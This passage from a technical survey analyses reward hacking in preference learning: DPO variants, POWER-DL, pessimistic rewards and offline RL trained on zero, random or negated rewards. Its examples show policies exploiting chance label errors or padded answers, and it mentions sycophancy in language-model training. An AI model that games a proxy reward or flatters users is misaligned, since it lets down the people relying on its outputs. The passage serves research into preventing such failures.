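The paper's caption for these results gives their source as IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, probably by mistake. The introduction reports the same rise from 32.0% to 39.2% as a result on summaries, and the IMDB test uses a different measure. The pessimistic reward won more often at every sample size, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points at 16 samples to 2.6 at 128. The ordinary reward's win rate had not begun to fall by 128 samples, so these figures do not show how the two would compare once best-of-N sampling overoptimises.

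*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, but does so by penalising unfamiliar responses. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error can serve as the penalty because it is small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones. The paper proves that the penalty improves on plain best-of-N sampling in a deliberately simplified setting with linear and two-layer networks.

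PPO is a harder test of PET's main claim than choosing among 128 samples, because training can move a policy much further. Xu and colleagues ran PPO on both reward models, with and without a KL penalty.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

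Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward nearly always lost to the human summaries, while the policy trained on the pessimistic reward was the best of the four. That policy also moved very far from the reference model, so, as with P3O, a large KL divergence did not mean poor summaries. Combining the pessimistic reward with a KL penalty was worse than using either alone. For a developer, the fair comparison is with ordinary PPO and its usual KL penalty. The gain over that was only 0.6 percentage points, so on this task PET replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it.

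The same paper compares PET with other offline methods. The TL;DR column again gives win rates against human summaries. In the IMDB task, the model must write a positive continuation of a film review, and the score is the likelihood that the continuation is positive.

| Method | TL;DR | IMDB |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 25.6 | 89.6 |
| Best-of-N, ordinary reward | 32.0 | 90.7 |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 34.0 | 93.5 |
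| DPO | 38.8 | 95.0 |
| χPO | 39.2 | 92.8 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2 | 91.8 |
| PPO on PET's reward, no KL penalty | 40.8 | 98.3 |

Liu and colleagues' method did worse than plain DPO on both tasks, although it had beaten DPO in their own experiments with larger chat models. The supervised term has therefore not consistently improved results in practice, despite the theoretical case for it.

The TL;DR results depend on one judge model. If that judge favoured a certain length or style, the ranking of methods within two points of each other could easily change, as the helpfulness results for Nash-EMA suggest. In direct comparisons under the same judge, PET's policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time against the six alternatives. IMDB avoids this problem because the model that scores the continuations also produced the preference labels, so it defines the true reward. PET's lead is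 larger on IMDB, at 3.3 points over DPO and 6.5 over PPO with a KL penalty, with about a quarter of the data that Rafailov and colleagues used. However, producing positive sentiment is a much simpler goal than writing a good summary.

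## Sparse labels that overrate bad responses and underrate good ones

Pessimism guards against estimated rewards that are too high. But a label that is wrong by chance can also make a good response look bad, and if the starting model already writes that response often, training on the label makes the model worse. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two kinds of reward hacking that affect responses with few comparisons. In Type I, a poor response looks good by chance, and the trained policy writes it too often. In Type II, a good response looks bad by chance, and the trained policy writes it less often than the starting model did. Their proofs use problems with only three possible responses.

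### A poor response that wins its only comparison

The three responses are P, Q and a rare response. P has a true reward of 1 and the rare response has a true reward of 0. Each of the $n$ comparisons in the dataset pairs P with the rare response with probability $1/n$, and otherwise pairs P with Q. The rare response appears exactly once with probability at least $1/e$, or 37%, and it then beats P 27% of the time. So in at least 9.9% of datasets, the rare response appears exactly once and beats P, however large $n$ is.

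The policy gives each response a score between 0 and 1 and produces it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score, so no response can be more than 2.72 times as likely as another. The best policy of this kind gives a score of 1 to responses with reward 1 and 0 to the others. To simplify the problem, Rashidinejad and Tian assume that the learner is given the best scores for P and Q and only has to fit the rare response's score $s$.

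In DPO, the normalising constant cancels within each pair, so the comparisons of P with Q do not contain $s$. If the rare response started with a score of $s_0$ and won its one comparison, the only part of the loss that depends on $s$ is

$$-\frac1n\log\sigma\big(\beta(s-s_0)\big).$$

This falls as $s$ rises, so training raises $s$ to 1, the same score as P. Changing $\beta$ makes the curve steeper or flatter but doesn't move its lowest point, and further comparisons of P with Q don't affect it. The table shows the result for two versions of the problem, which differ in Q's reward and the starting model.

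| Reward of Q | Policy | P | Q | Rare response | Average true reward |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0 | Best policy | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.58 |
| 0 | After DPO | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.42 |
| 1 | Starting model, also the best policy | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 1 | After DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

SimPO, which drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, reaches the same policies in both versions. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, reaches them at least in the version where Q has no reward. χPO, which uses a chi-squared penalty, fails in the other version for any $\beta$ up to 1/3, which includes the values used in practice.

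The example holds however large $n$ is only because the rare response's share of the data shrinks as $n$ grows, so that it always appears about once. If its share were fixed, more data would eventually correct the error. The failure also occurs in only about a tenth of datasets, so the average loss is less than 0.02. But in a real preference dataset, most responses appear in a single pair, and collecting more data mostly adds new responses that also appear only once.

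Rashidinejad and Tian consider their example more realistic than earlier ones because the rewards are bounded and the misleading response appears in the data. In Huang and colleagues' example against DPO, the overrated response appears in no comparison, so gradient training that fits a separate score for each response would leave that response's score unchanged.

### Why staying close to the starting model does not prevent this

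In the version where Q has no reward, the policy that DPO learns has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the starting model, compared with 0.12 for the best policy. A KL penalty would therefore penalize the hacked policy less than the best one. In the other version, training moves the policy by only 0.10 nats, which accounts for the whole loss of reward.

A chi-squared penalty does not help either, because it also measures distance from the starting model rather than from the data. When Q has a reward of 1, raising the rare response's probability from 16% to 33% gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.24 from the starting model, but about 220 from the data distribution with $n=1{,}000$. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that this does not contradict χPO's guarantee, because the starting model did not write the responses in the dataset.

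### A good response that loses its only comparison

For Type II reward hacking, Rashidinejad and Tian change the rewards but keep the same comparisons. P and Q now have a reward of 0, and the rare response has a reward of 1. The starting model, which writes the rare response 58% of the time, is already the best policy available. In at least 9.9% of datasets, the rare response appears once and loses to P.

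DPO's loss now falls as $s$ falls, so training lowers the rare response's score to 0. The policy then produces all three responses equally often, and its average reward drops from 0.58 to 0.33. SimPO reaches the same policy, and so does χPO for any $\beta$ up to 1. IPO can stop earlier because its loss has a finite target, but when its own weight $\tau$ is below 1, average reward still drops by more than 0.1.

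The guarantees for pessimistic methods do not help here because the two well-covered responses are worthless. A better analysis of the labels would not help either, since a good response that lost by chance has the same labels as a poor one that lost on merit. Only the starting model contains evidence that the rare response is good.

### POWER and its weighted entropy

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type I reward hacking is called POWER. It keeps the max-min objective that Liu and colleagues used but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy,

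$$H_w(\pi)=-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

which is the ordinary entropy if every weight $w(y)$ is 1. The bonus favours policies that spread their probability widely, and it does not involve the reference model. With $\mathcal L(r)$ for the preference loss and $\pi_b$ for the baseline policy, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\mathcal L(r)+\eta\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]+\beta H_w(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

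The reduction to a single loss follows the same route as for Liu and colleagues' method. After swapping the maximum and the minimum, we need the best policy $\pi_r$ for a fixed reward. Setting the derivative to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,w(y)\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)+1\big]+\lambda(x).$$

The constant $\lambda(x)$ cancels within each pair. Rashidinejad and Tian choose the preferred responses as the baseline and the inverse of the response's length in tokens, $1/|y|$, as the weight. The loss becomes

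$$-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+1}{|y_w|}-\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)+1}{|y_l|}\right)\right]-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right].$$

The first expectation compares the two responses by their average log-probability per token, much as SimPO does. The second is a supervised loss on the preferred responses, also averaged per token.

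The derivation is exact only when all weights are equal. It treats the average weight of the policy's own responses as a constant, although that average changes with the policy. For responses of at least 100 tokens, the missing term is at most $0.01\,\eta\beta$, so omitting it should have little effect.

An entropy-based bound has an advantage when the best responses in the dataset came from other models. The bound for Liu and colleagues' method grows with the KL divergence between the comparator and the reference model, which can be very large for responses that the reference model would hardly ever write. POWER's bound instead contains the comparator's length-weighted entropy. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, ordinary entropy can reach about 1,040 nats, but the length-weighted entropy cannot exceed 15.

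POWER's guarantee otherwise has the same conditions as Liu and colleagues' and sets $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.012 for 7,000 pairs. The experiments used much larger values, from 1 to 20.

### Opposite effects of the supervised term

POWER finds the best policy in both versions of the Type I problem if $\eta$ is large enough. All three responses have a length of one token there, so every weight is 1 and the length weighting plays no part. The supervised term does the work. Its contribution to the loss, as a function of the rare response's score, is

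$$-\eta\beta\left[\frac{s}{n}-\log\big(e^{s}+e^{\theta_P}+e^{\theta_Q}\big)\right],$$

where $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$ are the scores of P and Q. Raising $s$ makes P and Q less likely, and almost all the preferred responses in the dataset are P or Q. The comparisons of P with Q, which had no influence on $s$ under DPO, now count against the rare response. With 1,000 comparisons and no reward for Q, any $\eta$ above about 0.005 is enough to outweigh the misleading label. The same argument applies to DPO with a supervised term, and Rashidinejad and Tian do not include that method among those that fail on Type I.

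In the Type II problem, the same supervised term does harm. The rare response is now the good one. The misleading label lowers its score, and the supervised term lowers it further because the response still hardly appears among the preferred ones. A larger $\eta$ only strengthens this effect. POWER loses 0.24, as does DPO.

### Dynamic labels

To protect good responses that the starting model already writes, Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training. Each pair has a label $l$ that starts at 1, meaning that training takes the recorded preference at face value. At $l=0$ it would train on the reverse preference, and values in between mix the two. (The pseudo-code starts the labels at 0, presumably by mistake.)

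For a pair of responses, let $d$ be the difference between their scores, $m$ the pair's share of all comparisons, $q$ the fraction of those comparisons that the usual winner wins, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. In the simplified case that Rashidinejad and Tian analyse, without a supervised term, each training step gives

$$d_{t+1}=d_t+\alpha m\Big[(2q-1)\,l_t-\big(\sigma(d_t)-(1-q)\big)\Big].$$

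The stationary label is the value of $l_t$ at which the bracket is zero and the pair stops influencing the policy:

$$\bar l_t=\frac{\sigma(d_t)-(1-q)}{2q-1},\qquad l_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,\bar l_t.$$

After each step, the label moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards what the policy already prefers. The policy learns the labelled preference for a common pair before the label has moved much, but for a rare pair the label moves before the policy has learned it.

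Combining the two equations makes the effect easier to see. Each step changes $d$ and $l$ in a fixed proportion, so we can eliminate the label:

$$d_{t+1}=d_t+\alpha m\big(q-\sigma(d_t)\big)-\gamma\,(d_t-d_0).$$

The term with $\alpha m$ is ordinary training towards the observed win rate, and it weakens as the pair becomes rarer. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the gap back to its starting value $d_0$ with the same strength for every pair. Unlike a divergence penalty, this pull does not depend on how often the policy generates the two responses. It has little effect on pairs with many comparisons.

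In the Type II problem with 1,000 comparisons, the starting model implies a 26.9% chance that P beats the rare response. Ordinary training on the single label would raise that figure for as long as the policy allowed. With dynamic labels, $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, it settles at 28.3%. Under the same settings, a pair that makes up half the dataset and has a win rate of 80% and a starting value of 50% settles at 77.5%. According to Rashidinejad and Tian's theorem, well-covered pairs converge to the observed win rate, but the equations imply that they stop slightly short of it, by $\gamma(d-d_0)/(\alpha m)$.

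Dynamic labels discount a rare label whether it is right or wrong. In the Type I version with a uniform starting model, they leave the rare response as likely as P, the same poor result DPO reached after a misleading label. This happens even when the label correctly favours P, as it does 73% of the time. The method therefore helps with rare responses only to the extent that the starting model already gave them suitable probabilities.

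The full algorithm, POWER-DL, combines dynamic labels with the supervised term. Rashidinejad and Tian analyse the two parts separately and leave a joint analysis to future work. The parts conflict in the Type II problem, because the supervised losses on the other pairs would keep lowering the good response's score after its own label had faded. Rashidinejad and Tian suggest choosing $\eta$ and $\gamma$ based on how good the starting model is compared with the data.

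Language models raise another difficulty because nearly every pair in the dataset appears only once. The count $m$ is therefore the same for nearly all pairs and cannot separate well-covered pairs from poorly covered ones. The experiments set $q$ to 1 because there is usually only one label per pair. If the policy learns a preference quickly from similar pairs, its label may stay close to 1, while the label of a preference without such support falls. The method could plausibly work this way, but the theorem does not cover this mechanism.

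### Four settings with Llama-3-8B

Rashidinejad and Tian compared POWER-DL with 13 other methods in four settings, a "base" and an "instruct" setting for each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 preference pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In the base settings, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on example conversations and then trained it on the dataset's existing preference pairs, whose responses came from other models. In the instruct settings, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled 5 or 10 responses to each of the dataset's prompts, and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

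The first table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
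| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

The second gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. In both tests, a GPT-4 model judges the answers against those of another GPT-4 model.

| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 2.4 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 |
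| DPO | 10.0 | 29.6 | 13.3 | 38.4 |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 7.9 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| χPO | 5.1 | 35.8 | 8.9 | 34.7 |
| SimPO | 13.7 | 32.6 | 16.4 | 26.8 |
| POWER | 19.0 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 38.0 |
| POWER-DL | 21.5 | 34.8 | 17.3 | 41.5 |

POWER-DL has the highest score in seven of the eight columns. The exception is Arena-Hard in the HelpSteer2 instruct setting, where χPO scores 35.8% and POWER-DL 34.8%, a difference too small to mean much on a test of 500 prompts. Without the correction for length, five methods beat POWER-DL on AlpacaEval 2 in the UltraFeedback instruct setting, where the best of them scores 45.6% and POWER-DL 43.8%. The main result also held for Mistral-7B, where POWER-DL beat DPO by 4.7 to 7.9 points on the length-controlled measure.

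χPO's results fit its theory fairly well. In the base settings, where other models wrote the responses, it scored far below DPO. In the instruct settings, where the starting model wrote them, it matched or beat DPO in three of four comparisons.

POWER-DL's lead is harder to attribute to its protection against reward hacking. In the HelpSteer2 base setting, it beats DPO by 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, but SimPO, which fails on both types of example, beats DPO by 6.8. So about half of the largest gain is available without the supervised term or dynamic labels. Without dynamic labels, POWER is slightly worse than SimPO in the UltraFeedback base setting. Dynamic labels help more consistently, adding 2.0 to 3.6 points to POWER on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.3 to 3.5 on Arena-Hard.

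The instruct settings are also poorly suited to testing a theory about chance labels. As in the gold-reward experiment, a reward model chose the labels, so these datasets contain none of the random reversals that both examples depend on. POWER-DL still beat DPO there by 6.3 and 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. Correcting random reversals cannot explain these gains, though the method may also help with other errors in the reward model's scores.

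### What the win rates can show

A win rate measures how much a judge likes the final answers. The Llama experiments report one tuned result per method and, unlike the gold-reward experiments, do not track proxy reward and true quality through training. Every method in the tables improved on its starting model, so DPO's lower scores could mean that it exploited chance errors or that it learned less from the good labels. A more direct test would plant a few misleading labels on rare responses and measure how often each policy went on to write such responses.

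Rashidinejad and Tian chose each method's settings by how well the trained model ranked held-out preference pairs, a procedure that also did not check for hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, stresses that a reward must not only predict existing labels well but also be reliable on the responses that optimisation favours. Held-out pairs contain few such responses.

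Correcting for length also doesn't remove the judge's other biases, such as favoring answers that sound thoughtful. Rashidinejad and Tian print sample answers to a riddle that describes two racehorses, One One and Two Two, and asks how many horses are in the story. GPT-4 and the starting model answer two, while POWER-DL's model answers that the number could be anywhere from two to many, since other horses may have run in the races. Rashidinejad and Tian present this as deeper reasoning, but a user who wanted the answer might consider it worse.

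POWER-DL had mixed results on tests with fixed answers, which don't rely on the judge. In the HelpSteer2 base setting, it raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 49.5 to 61.0, while DPO reached 51.0. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, POWER-DL scored 36.5, close to the starting model's 37.1. DPO fell to 32.5 and SimPO to 23.4, but DPO with a supervised loss rose to 42.1 and χPO to 41.7.

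The largest gains that Rashidinejad and Tian cite on these tests come from the UltraFeedback base setting, and they are doubtful. In that setting, POWER-DL and ROPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels, have identical results on all eight tests, and DPO and SimPO have identical results on seven. At least some of these rows are probably copying errors.

### A penalty based on the network of comparisons

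Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, address the same problem of rarely compared responses. They do not test POWER-DL, but their method measures coverage explicitly. For each prompt, they draw a network in which the responses are points and each comparison is a link. Uncertainty then behaves like electrical resistance. A hundred comparisons between two responses give a resistance of 0.01 and a single comparison gives 1, while resistances along a chain add up. Each response gets a penalty $\kappa(x,y)$ that grows with its resistance to the rest of the network, and the cautious policy is

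$$\pi_{\mathrm{robust}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This formula adjusts a policy already trained with DPO, without retraining it. In the Type I problem with 1,000 comparisons, the penalty on the rare response is twice the penalty on P or Q. The penalties depend only on the counts, so they are the same in the Type II problem as in the Type I problem, and the method also suppresses the good rare response.

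In a small simulated grid world with uneven coverage, the method achieved a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and had 73% fewer constraint violations. The method does not carry over easily to language models. If a prompt has only one recorded pair, both responses get the same penalty, so the penalties cancel. A response outside the network has no finite penalty.

For their language model test, Ahmed and colleagues therefore used a different score based on how clearly a 0.5-billion-parameter model separated the two responses in a pair. The model's accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval from 48% to about 67%. The average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 23.05, but a wider gap at the same accuracy is not evidence of better responses.

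## When the reward is wrong on responses the dataset covers well

Pessimistic methods lower the reward where labels are scarce, so they do little about reward errors where labels are plentiful. Suppose raters score answers between 0 and 1. A concise answer has a true mean of 0.7, and raters score it correctly. A padded answer has a true mean of 0.5, but its length impresses the raters, who give it 0.8 on average. The table shows the 95% Hoeffding margin for the padded answer and the resulting lower bound if the observed mean is exactly 0.8.

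| Ratings | Margin | Lower bound | True mean |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The lower bound stays below the true mean only up to 20 ratings, and further ratings bring it closer to the wrong value. If the concise answer has as many ratings as the padded one, their margins are the same, so the padded answer ranks first at every sample size. The support rule allows both answers, and an ensemble trained on these ratings would make the same error.

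The harm from a wrong reward on well-covered responses depends on what else the dataset contains. If almost everything in it is good, a method that stays close to the data can do well even with a useless reward, as experiments on simulated robots have shown.

### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five offline algorithms on existing datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) are popular in practice, and the Decision Transformer imitates recorded behaviour that led to a chosen total reward.

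The tests used 15 D4RL datasets for three simulated robots (a hopper, a walker and a running "half-cheetah") and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The table gives ATAC's D4RL scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "replay" data come from many policies, and "medium-expert" data mix mediocre and expert behaviour.

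| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
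| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, training with any of the three wrong rewards scored higher than training with the true one, and about 40 points higher than imitation. This is surprising because the true reward is higher when the hopper stays upright and moves forward, so the negated reward penalises both.

### Why the hopper stays upright

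Hopper and walker episodes end when the robot falls. When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which it fell, so a fall leads to a situation the data do not contain. A pessimistic algorithm gives such situations a very low value.

Suppose the negated reward is −1 for every step upright, and a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $0.99^t$. Staying upright forever is then worth −100. If the algorithm values anything outside the data at −200, falling after 20 steps is worth about −182, of which −18 comes from the upright steps and −164 from what follows. The policy therefore learns to stay upright, even though the reward penalises every upright step. An algorithm that treated a fall as the end of the episode, with no reward afterwards, would value the same fall at −18 and learn to fall.

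Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to the constraint that the policy never leaves the support of the data. Whether this leads to good behaviour depends on the policies that satisfy the constraint. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that solves the constrained problem for a wrong reward $\tilde r$. The data have a positive bias of $1/\epsilon$ if

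$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi)\le\epsilon$$

for every such solution and every $\tilde r$ in a chosen class, where $J$ is the true return and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. (The full definition allows approximate solutions a slightly larger loss.) The dataset must also cover the best policy, and the analysis ignores the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

The condition holds if an optimal policy produced all the data, because the agent can then stay within the data only by following that policy. It can also hold for poor data if longer episodes are closer to optimal. In a small grid world, for example, Li and colleagues ended episodes when the agent touched lava and let it stay at the goal indefinitely. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration algorithm reached the goal with all three wrong rewards, while imitation failed.

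Staying within the data achieves only part of what most tasks require. In the hopper dataset collected with a random policy, episodes last 22 steps on average. ATAC trained on the negated reward kept the hopper upright for 959 of 1,000 steps, but scored only 30.5 because it hardly moved forward.

### Where wrong rewards fail

Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how well the robot ran. The robot can stay within the medium-expert data by running well or badly, and only the reward distinguishes the two. ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but at most 46.4 with the wrong rewards, well below the 67.9 that imitation scored.

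Varied data also make the reward matter more. On the hopper replay data, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward, higher than on the medium data, but only 48.1 with the negated reward. In the theory of pessimism, wider coverage lets the learner compete with better policies. Li and colleagues add that when the reward is wrong, wider coverage also increases the number of bad policies the learner could select.

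The failures are harder to interpret for other algorithms. CQL's score on the medium walker data fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zeros and 1.2 with random numbers. But when Li and colleagues kept the true reward and only deleted the falls, CQL scored 2.1, so the deletion alone was enough to cause the collapse. They suspect the deletion made training unstable. On the random hopper data, however, deleting the falls raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for much of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards there.

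The strong results also depended on the true reward because, for each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings and kept the one that scored best on the true reward. A developer who has only a wrong reward cannot choose settings this way. The choice was also sometimes unreliable because it rested on two training runs. PSPI with random rewards on the medium-expert hopper data averaged 101.1 in those runs but 58.8 in ten new ones.

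Li and colleagues created some of the bias in the robot-arm tasks themselves. The original Meta-World episodes all last 500 steps, whether or not the arm succeeds, and generally have no positive bias. The researchers ended an episode when the arm reached its goal and marked that ending as final, so that success no longer led outside the data. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC then succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with the wrong rewards, compared with 58% for imitation. On a bin-picking task, ATAC succeeded 41% of the time with the true reward and 49% when every reward was zero, while imitation succeeded 72% of the time.

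Developers could deliberately choose training data to make policies safer. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks with safety limits by removing every unsafe step from the data and training ATAC on the rest. Its policies met the limit on 9 tasks, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each task met it on 7. But on the four tasks that involve moving in circles, ATAC's policies exceeded the limit by a factor of about 3 to 6, so removing unsafe steps did not reliably produce safe behaviour.

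### Benchmarks that hardly test the reward

If a policy can succeed with a wrong reward, its success is weak evidence that a learned reward is good. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked 17 D4RL datasets for this problem in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average, then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected.

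On the medium hopper data, AWR's average return was 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the constant average. On the medium half-cheetah data, the returns were 4,096 and 3,984. But in a maze where the data consist of trips to random places, the return was 135 with the true reward and 31 with the constant one. Shin and colleagues kept five datasets on which uninformative rewards lowered performance by at least 20% on their measure: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a kitchen robot and the random half-cheetah data.

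Imitation, a simpler explanation than a survival instinct, accounts for part of the result. When all rewards are zero, AWR weights all recorded actions equally, so it imitates the data. Shin and colleagues conclude that expert data need no reward. Their figures support this only weakly, because AWR did badly on expert data even with the true reward. Its return on the half-cheetah was 468 with expert data and 4,096 with medium data.

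Shin and colleagues also learned rewards from small numbers of comparisons. They selected pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, and a simulated rater with access to the true reward compared each pair. In the next table, 0 is a random policy's performance and 100 is AWR's performance with the true reward. The constant-reward column is calculated from their raw returns, assuming that their "random" column reports the return of a random policy.

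| Dataset | Constant reward | Learned reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hopper, medium | 103.6 | 93.6 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 97.5 | 103.0 |
| Small maze | 12.8 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze | −15.9 | 86.4 |

A score of 93.6 on the hopper is weak evidence of successful reward learning, because a constant reward does better. Almost the same score in the small maze is much stronger evidence, since a constant reward achieves very little there.

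In an open maze, the dataset contained trips between random points. A reward learned from a person's comparisons taught the policy to join parts of different trips and circle the maze anticlockwise, which no recorded episode showed. Offline preference learning can therefore add a great deal, but a benchmark measures this only if the dataset allows for bad behaviour as well as good. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, to show how much an algorithm gains from the reward and how much from the data.

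### Preferences on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a learned reward overrates a step that appears in the data. In its example, the dataset includes the routes 1→3→5, 1→4→6 and 2→4→5, and the best route from state 1 is 1→3→5. The step 4→5 has a true reward of 2, but its learned reward is 3. An algorithm that adds up rewards step by step then prefers 1→4→5, which joins parts of two recorded routes. Every step of this route appears in the data, so a rule that excludes only unrecorded steps would allow it.

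Their remedy, called DTR, initially trusts recorded routes as wholes. Its policy is a Decision Transformer that imitates the actions on a recorded route, given the total learned reward of that route. From state 1, it can compare only the recorded totals for 1→3→5 and 1→4→6. Training then gradually adds a term that favours actions with high estimated values:

$$\mathcal L_\pi=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}-\lambda_t\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s,\hat a)\big].$$

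The weight $\lambda_t$ starts at zero and grows linearly, so the policy begins to combine routes only after it has learned the good recorded ones. DTR also puts several reward models on a common scale and averages them. The Q-values still come from the learned reward, so a systematic error in the labels can distort the policy.

Tu and colleagues tested DTR on nine D4RL datasets, three for each robot, using crowdsourced human preference labels. DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method. Tu and colleagues did not train on wrong rewards, but Li and colleagues had earlier done so with the same robots and types of data. The next table combines results from the two papers.

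| Method | Reward | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| ATAC | true | 84.3 |
| DTR | learned from people | 82.9 |
| IQL | learned from people | 73.3 |
| Shin and colleagues' method | learned from preferences | 71.7 |
| ATAC | zero | 70.0 |
| ATAC | random | 68.6 |
| Decision Transformer | learned from people | 67.5 |
| ATAC | negated | 60.0 |
| TD3BC | learned from people | 51.9 |

The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different implementations and ATAC's settings were chosen using the true score. But ATAC with all rewards set to zero beat two of the methods that learned from human preferences and nearly matched two others. DTR's lead over it is largest where the reward matters most. On the medium-expert half-cheetah data, DTR scored 91.9 and zero-reward ATAC scored 46.4, so the human labels clearly helped. But zero-reward ATAC scored 94.0 on the medium hopper data, above DTR's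 90.7, so DTR's score there is not evidence that its reward was good.

### Preference data contain good and bad responses

Preference datasets for language models are more like the medium-expert half-cheetah data than the medium hopper data. Every preferred response comes with a rejected one, so a policy can stay within the data's support and still write poor responses. Text generation also has no equivalent of a fall, since a padded or flattering answer ends normally and each of its tokens can be likely under the data distribution.

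In Blank and colleagues' experiment with the Olmo 3 data, swapping the preferred and rejected labels almost eliminated sycophancy, which illustrates how much the labels can matter. They trained with DPO, which is not a pessimistic method, so this is not a direct counterpart to the hopper experiment. Filtering out suspect pairs worked less well here than on the safety tasks.

Li and colleagues warn that a dataset can also be biased against what its users want. Pessimism then keeps the policy close to unwanted behaviour, and even the correct reward may not help if the data contain no good alternative. They give the example of social prejudice, which they say may be hard to remove by relabelling the data with a different reward.

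Length is the easiest such bias to measure. Gupta and colleagues measured it in Nash-EMA's answers. Eisenstein and colleagues measured it in summaries, which became too long or too short depending on what training rewarded. Some of this change in length may come from extrapolation beyond the lengths in the data. Blank and colleagues' pushback test is a comparable measurement for flattery.

### A small average error and a large loss

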